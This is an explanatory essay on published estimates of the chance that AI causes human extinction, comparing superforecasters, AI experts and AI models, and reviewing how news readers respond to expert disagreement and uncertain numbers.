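FRI's case for the models is that one had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting skill. According to Epoch AI, the test takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, such as records of armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices. These questions are answered soon, so a good score doesn't show that a model can forecast as far ahead as 2100, a problem that already applied to the superforecasters.

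In November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, described two further gaps after talking to people at FRI. The first is on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on these, and the people he spoke to believed the models were still behind the best superforecasters. The 1.42 is an answer to a conditional question. The second gap is in forecasts about AI itself. Alexander wrote that the best human and AI forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they had given only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

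The models may also be repeating what they have read. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", without specifying a date. The question's wording came from a survey that 1,321 AI researchers had already answered.

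| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 AI models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

Kauk does not believe that the researchers are clueless and the models know the answer, as the reasoning in The Irish Times would imply. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and he thinks the models probably give something like an average of what people have published. Later models agreed more closely than earlier ones, but they may just share more of their training data. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on the risk that does not exist among humans.

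His result is useful here because it separates agreement from knowledge. Members of a group can agree because they copied the same source or disagree because they know different things, so the amount of scatter alone can't show how much they know.

It also bears indirectly on the dashboard. Kauk's models could not search the web, and he put a different question, in a single English wording, to a much wider range of models. But AIRO's 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is almost the same as the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, a figure the models have very likely encountered. This may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the estimate Harford used to get away from human guesses is partly based on them.

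Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as simple copying. Models that cost more to use, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with a typical model giving 7.0% at the cheap end and 13.2% at the expensive end. When models reasoned for longer, their best guess hardly changed, but the upper limit of their range rose. He presents both findings as associations, and price is only a rough measure of ability.

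### A hunch with a percent sign

Shendruk made the case about method most bluntly, calling a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". People hear ">10%" and think of a measurement, she wrote, when nobody has measured or calculated anything. By contrast, a rain forecast is based on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a hundred years of safety data.

She then used the tournament to show how widely hunches vary. She noted that in nearly every group, individual estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75%. The generalists who study risks to humanity had the highest group median, 4.75%, compared with 3% for the AI specialists. Unlike The Irish Times, she included the experts, so readers of her chart could compare the groups.

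Her reading of the chart is weaker. The lowest and highest answers reflect two unusual people more than the group, and the gap between them can widen but never narrow as a group grows. She also wrote that nothing since had matched the tournament's scale, which is right if scale means the amount of work per person. But FRI's panel has 277 experts, and she herself cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers.

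Shendruk argued that combining forecasts turns many baseless numbers into a single baseless one. She is right if the forecasters know nothing. On the tournament's short-term questions, however, the group's median beat a typical member's forecast. Averaging helps when people each know a little and make different mistakes. Shendruk did not show that extinction forecasts fail to meet these conditions, though nobody can show that they do.

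Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint more carefully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement.

Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and the choice of comparison group might change the answer by a fifth or so. People have suggested comparison groups for extinction from AI too, including the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anybody will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

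Theory can support a probability when someone understands the whole mechanism. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a man that night at exactly two-thirds because he knows the man is breaking open six busts of Napoleon in search of a jewel. Among real risks to humanity, asteroid strikes come closest to this, since astronomers can combine physics with a record of past impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how societies and AI systems will behave.

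That leaves forecasters with only their judgement, and Shendruk quotes the two as saying that nothing makes forecasters' hunches "more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's". The rest of the argument doesn't support this claim. An absence of past cases and theories shows that nobody has a reliable figure, but not that all guesses are equally good. Someone who has spent 80 hours on the arguments, as FRI's sceptics did, may still be wrong, but is less likely to have made an elementary mistake than someone who answers in a minute.

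Some people who use these numbers concede part of the complaint. Valentine (2026) wrote in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, a post on LessWrong, that a 20% chance of AI killing everyone means something like "it seems unlikely but far from impossible" on that forum, where many people state their p(doom). Ordinary readers take it as the result of a procedure, because most of the probabilities they see are produced that way, from rain forecasts to surgery odds. Valentine compared it with a financial adviser who tells a client that the portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry, even if the guess was sincere. Newspapers could fix some of this by briefly explaining where a number came from, which most of the September stories about Hubinger did not do.

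### What governments may do with a guess

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using a probability of extinction to justify burdensome rules, such as a limit on releasing AI models that anybody can download and change. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They do not object to forecasting as research, or to companies that want to use it.

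The argument depends on the disagreement between forecasters. When informed people give 0.38% and 3% after four months of debate, it is hard to call either side unreasonable. A minister who said "the risk is 3%, therefore we must ban this" would be relying on a number that careful people had considered and rejected.

The same holds for a minister who said "the risk is 0.38%, therefore we need do nothing". Leaving companies alone also imposes the belief that the danger is small enough to accept on people who might reasonably reject it. Véliz's remark to The Irish Times supports this point. She said that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions, much as bankers before 2008 gambled with other people's lives more than their own. Numbers too weak to justify rules are also too weak to justify having none, and governments have to choose one or the other.

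The low estimates have another weakness as an argument against regulation. A reader who commented on Hanania's article pointed out that forecasters may give low odds because they expect governments to step in. Many of the tournament's less worried participants did write that they expected this. A government that stayed out because of their low odds would remove one of the reasons the odds were low.

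### When 2% and 17% lead to the same decision

Hanania wrote that people can usually rely on a consensus among experts. In a chart from the 2022 tournament, he saw estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 ranging from 0.1% to 100%, spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step takes up the same space. He concluded that the field "can't agree on anything".

Even by his own description, most of the experts agree that the danger is worth worrying about, though they disagree widely about its size. If answers spread evenly over a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, a third fall between 0.1% and 1%, a third between 1% and 10%, and a third above 10%. Two-thirds of the experts would then put the chance of human extinction above 1%, and the median would be about 3.2%, close to the AI experts' actual median. In a December 2024 survey that he also cited, about three-quarters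 of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or more.

Another of his readers gave what may be the best reply to all of these writers. The reader thought that chances of 2% and 17% call for very similar policies, because in either case the sensible aim is to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. If one doctor put a patient's chance of cancer at 2% and another put it at 17%, the patient would know that at least one of them was wrong but would still have the biopsy.

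Some people with low estimates still take the risk seriously. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, a question-and-answer page, reports that Ben Garfinkel put the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.4% but thought major efforts to understand and reduce it were justified. His estimate is close to the superforecasters' figure, though theirs is for a different outcome and date. One of the sceptics in FRI's study saw no reason for governments to treat a 1% chance of disaster differently from a 25% chance.

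The reply has limits, because the exact risk matters more when a policy has large downsides. Suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI, and count only the 8 billion or so people alive now. The policy would save about 3 million lives on average at the superforecasters' 0.38%, and 24 million at the AI experts' 3%. A rule that makes companies let outsiders test their models would have small downsides by comparison, so both groups should want it if it worked. But if a long halt to AI development delayed medical advances that would have saved 10 million people, it would lose more lives than it saved at 0.38%, though not at 3%. The downsides in both examples are invented to illustrate the pattern.

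Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for expensive measures, where a factor of eight can reverse the decision and nobody can say which figure is right. A government could take cheaper measures without settling the question, for example by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a response. The newsletter post on AI resilience suggests that a funder could promise $100 million for use once an AI-enabled cyberattack has caused more than $1 billion in damage. People could agree to this whether they expect such an attack next year or never.

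## How readers interpret reports that experts disagree

Writers often assume they know how readers will interpret a number. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside AI laboratories may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for great uncertainty, but outsiders take it as a safety warning, as they would if Boeing's head of safety announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Hanania concluded from the spread of estimates that the field couldn't agree on anything. Researchers have tested how common some of these reactions are, though mostly with topics other than AI.

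### Bias, incompetence or a complicated world

Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, surveyed 342 Americans online about 56 things that experts forecast, such as the unemployment rate, the number of murders and whether the Bengal tiger will die out. Each person rated seven topics on how often they thought experts disagreed, how complex and random the topic was, and how knowledgeable, competent, biased and open about uncertainty the experts were.

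The researchers then averaged the ratings for each topic and looked for ratings that correlated with more perceived disagreement. They didn't ask people directly why experts disagree, which gave people less reason to pick a polite answer. But the results are correlations, so they can't show that one belief caused another.

No explanation stood out in the sample as a whole. Clearer patterns appeared when the researchers split the answers by people's scores on reasoning and number tests, and separately by how much people said they knew about a topic. The figures in brackets are regression coefficients, and those further from zero indicate a stronger link.

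| Respondents | What went with more perceived disagreement | Variation between topics explained |
|---|---|---|
| Higher test scores | More complexity (0.21), more bias (0.20), more randomness (0.18) | 46% |
| Lower test scores | Less competent experts (−0.35) | 11% |
| Claimed at least some knowledge of the topic | More bias (0.37) | 25% |
| Claimed little knowledge | Less competent experts (−0.41) | 20% |

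Dieckmann and colleagues concluded that most people will attribute expert disputes to incompetence or bias. That conclusion is a bit strong for people with lower test scores, whose view of the experts' competence explained only 11% of the variation. Earlier studies were mixed too. When one survey offered Americans incompetence, self-interest and lack of scientific knowledge as reasons for disputes about industrial risks, 55% chose all three.

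These explanations only loosely match the readings in the press. "Nobody knows" is closest to complexity and randomness, but only people with higher test scores linked disagreement to those, and they linked it to bias about as strongly. "The risk is overstated" is closer to bias or incompetence, if readers blame the worried experts. But they could just as easily attribute incompetence to the superforecasters, who usually have no special knowledge of AI. If a story gives both medians without explaining the gap, readers have to decide whom to blame.

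Seeing the disagreement as a puzzle is harder for readers, because they have to accept that competent, honest people can weigh the same evidence differently. Dieckmann and colleagues listed six possible causes of disagreement, but not this one. They put "worldviews" under bias, along with ideology and private interests, so when Matthews told Vox readers that the two sides had different worldviews, some may have taken it as an accusation. *Why do scientists disagree*, another article, includes a more neutral cause, which is that experts choose different methods because of their skills, preferences or the history of their field. It adds that one dispute can have several causes.

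None of the 56 topics was about AI, and participants rated how often they thought experts disagreed without seeing any conflicting forecasts. The deadlines ranged from six months to fifty years and made no significant difference to the ratings. A distant date may therefore not change whom people blame, though 2100 is further off than any deadline tested.

### A range from one source and a conflict between two

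Readers seem to react differently to "the figure is between 2% and 4%" than to "two groups of experts disagree", though both indicate that a number is uncertain. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments from 48 publications, with 38,947 participants. In each experiment, some people read a message about science that mentioned uncertainty and others read one that didn't.

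They sorted the messages into four types. Technical uncertainty is a range, a probability or an error margin. Consensus uncertainty is disagreement among scientists or conflict within the evidence. The other two are known gaps in knowledge and the general possibility that future research will change the conclusions. Consensus uncertainty produced most of the negative effects and had no positive effect in any of the experiments. Technical uncertainty had positive effects or none.

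"Negative" here means that people believed the message less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice. That may be the right response to disagreement about AI extinction risk. Someone who learns that superforecasters put the risk by 2100 at 0.38%, and then trusts Hubinger's "more than 10%" a little less, has not been misled.

The review counts the direction of effects, not their size. A newer meta-analysis by Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, estimates their size by combining results from 43 articles. Communicating epistemic uncertainty, meaning limits to what scientists know, raised credibility slightly (d = 0.09, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations). Consensus uncertainty lowered it slightly (d = −0.12), which on a bell curve moves the average reader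 from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. The effects of technical uncertainty also seem worse than in the earlier review.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) may explain why. It reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, people read an estimate of the number of tigers in India, the rise in global temperature or the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a numerical range, and some read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

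On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the words. The difference between the first two could have been chance. But when the researchers pooled the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly (d = −0.15) and the words lowered it much more (d = −0.55). Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed with the range (−0.03) and fell a little with the words (−0.21). Taken separately, most of the experiments showed no clear effect of the range.

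In the BBC experiment, some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw that it had risen to an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The second group thought the figure was a little less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the first group did. In the fourth experiment, people's views on immigration affected how much they trusted migration figures but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

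These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to print ranges. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* says that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public "is fine", but that is broader than the evidence, because van der Bles and colleagues tested facts about the present and past. A larger survey would narrow the range around an unemployment figure but not the range around a forecast for 2100. The researchers note that people tend to distinguish uncertainty about present or past facts from uncertainty about the future, and usually dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future.

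The size of the AI gap is less of an obstacle to applying these results than it looks. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is almost thirteen times the bottom, compared with an eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters, but trust in the number barely fell. It fell more, by about half a point out of seven, when people saw only the range.

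A report that the tournament "put the risk at between 0.38% and 3%" presents a disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts as a range. Readers might find a range more credible than an open disagreement, but the two groups did not agree on any figure within it. The wording also misdescribes the result, because 0.38% and 3% are the groups' medians, and individual answers went far beyond both.

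At the other extreme, Scribner told Axios readers that the odds "really depend on who you ask" and quoted Hinton calling all such numbers wild guesses. This may be the more honest description, but it combines conflict between sources with doubt expressed in words, the two forms of uncertainty that lowered credibility most in the experiments.

### Experiments on AI extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with opening lines, either all about AI as a threat to humanity, all about its present harms, or all about its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style differences would not affect the answers.

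Reading headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. There was no consistent sign that the headlines made people worry less about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which participants rated as more likely than extinction throughout.

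In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. They later decided that this wording mixed up likelihood with impact, and separated the two. A reader can become more convinced that AI could kill everyone without thinking it much more likely to happen, so the 0.28 does not measure a change in the probability readers assign to extinction.

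Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) focused more on what gets people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public involvement, and that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Their conclusion is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, but what mobilises people is a separate question from what helps them judge a probability.

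Only one of these studies asked people for a probability before and after they heard the arguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human survival. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

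Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys, and 61% of those gave the same estimate both times of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. The mean estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, but the median moved from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, which makes the shift look larger.

Newcomers to the subject were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept their estimates and two lowered them. People with settled views hardly changed their estimates in FRI's debates either. Most newspaper readers are probably closer to the newcomers, so the first estimate they read may influence them more than it would a tournament participant.

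The Harvard study has serious limits. It had no control group, the speaker is one of its two authors, and people who attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave when asked almost the same question in 2023. Participants chose from seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%". That range includes both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, so the survey couldn't have detected a shift from one to the other.

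People also became more confident in their answers, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, after an hour in which both sides got some time. A writer who believes "nobody knows" might hope for the opposite. A longer story that explains both cases could have the same effect, or a different one if the two sides were equally strong, unlike at Harvard, where the author represented one side and a moderator represented the other.

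### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond to seeing the AI experts' estimate of extinction risk (3%) next to the superforecasters' (0.38%). Researchers could run a simple test in which some readers see only the first estimate, others only the second, others both, and a last group both with a sentence on why the estimates differ. They could then ask readers what they think the risk is, whom they trust, and what governments should do.

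Research on conflict in science is the best guide so far. It suggests that readers who see both the superforecasters' and the AI experts' estimates will probably find each a little less credible than if they had seen it alone. Nobody can say which estimate would lose more credibility. Dieckmann and colleagues noted that researchers had yet to study systematically how people's explanations for a dispute affect which side they believe.

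The experiments are also a poor match for the September 2026 coverage, because Gustafson and Rice included only studies that presented the uncertainty within a single message. Someone who read about Hubinger's 10% one week and Bloomberg's 1 in 1,000 the next saw the conflicting estimates in separate stories, with different dates and definitions.

According to *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, people who believe that scientists disagree about the severity and causes of climate change are less willing to support action on it, and telling people that scientists agree makes them more likely to accept that humans are the cause. Climate scientists largely agree, so a reporter who gives the few dissenters equal space distorts expert opinion, a problem described in the University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016). By contrast, neither group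 in the tournament was a fringe, so printing both medians is not false balance.

### What a reporter can take from this

The table sets out what researchers have tested, in most cases with another subject.

| Detail in a story | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central figure with a numerical range | van der Bles and colleagues | Slightly less trust in the number, almost none lost in its source |
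| Doubt expressed only in words | van der Bles and colleagues | A clearer loss of trust in the number |
| Open conflict between experts | Guo and colleagues | A small loss of credibility |
| Familiar low odds for comparison | FRI's survey of the public | Much lower estimates of extinction |
| Date of the forecast | A study of AI and jobs | Slightly more worry, little change in policy views |
| Definition of extinction | No direct test | Unknown |
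| Forecasters' track record | No direct test | Unknown |
| Reasons for the gap | Recommended, not tested | Unknown |

*Future Shock or Future Shrug* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to different forecasts of when AI would transform work, with dates from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), people who read the earlier dates were slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but they didn't meaningfully change their views on when job losses would come or what government should do. If people respond to extinction forecasts the same way, changing Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade" may have changed readers' opinions very little, though they still need the date to compare his figure with others.

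It is also unclear how definitions affect readers' answers. Kestin and Soares asked their audience to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, and listed this instruction among the possible reasons for the high answers, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of the unusual audience. Writers have confused "extinction" with "the death of a tenth of humanity", but nobody seems to have compared how separate groups of readers respond to the two terms when given the same percentage.

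A forecaster's track record could well matter to readers who think disagreement means someone is incompetent. It could also mislead them if a reporter leaves out the superforecasters' weaker results on AI.

Dieckmann and colleagues suggested that writers briefly explain how randomness, complexity and the limits of what anyone can know lead experts to disagree. They expected this to make people less quick to suspect the experts, but they didn't test it. For the AI gap, limits of knowledge are only part of the explanation, since FRI's sceptical and worried forecasters also disagreed about when the harm would come. A reporter can say that in one sentence, and an experiment could test whether readers of that sentence still conclude that one side must be biased or incompetent.
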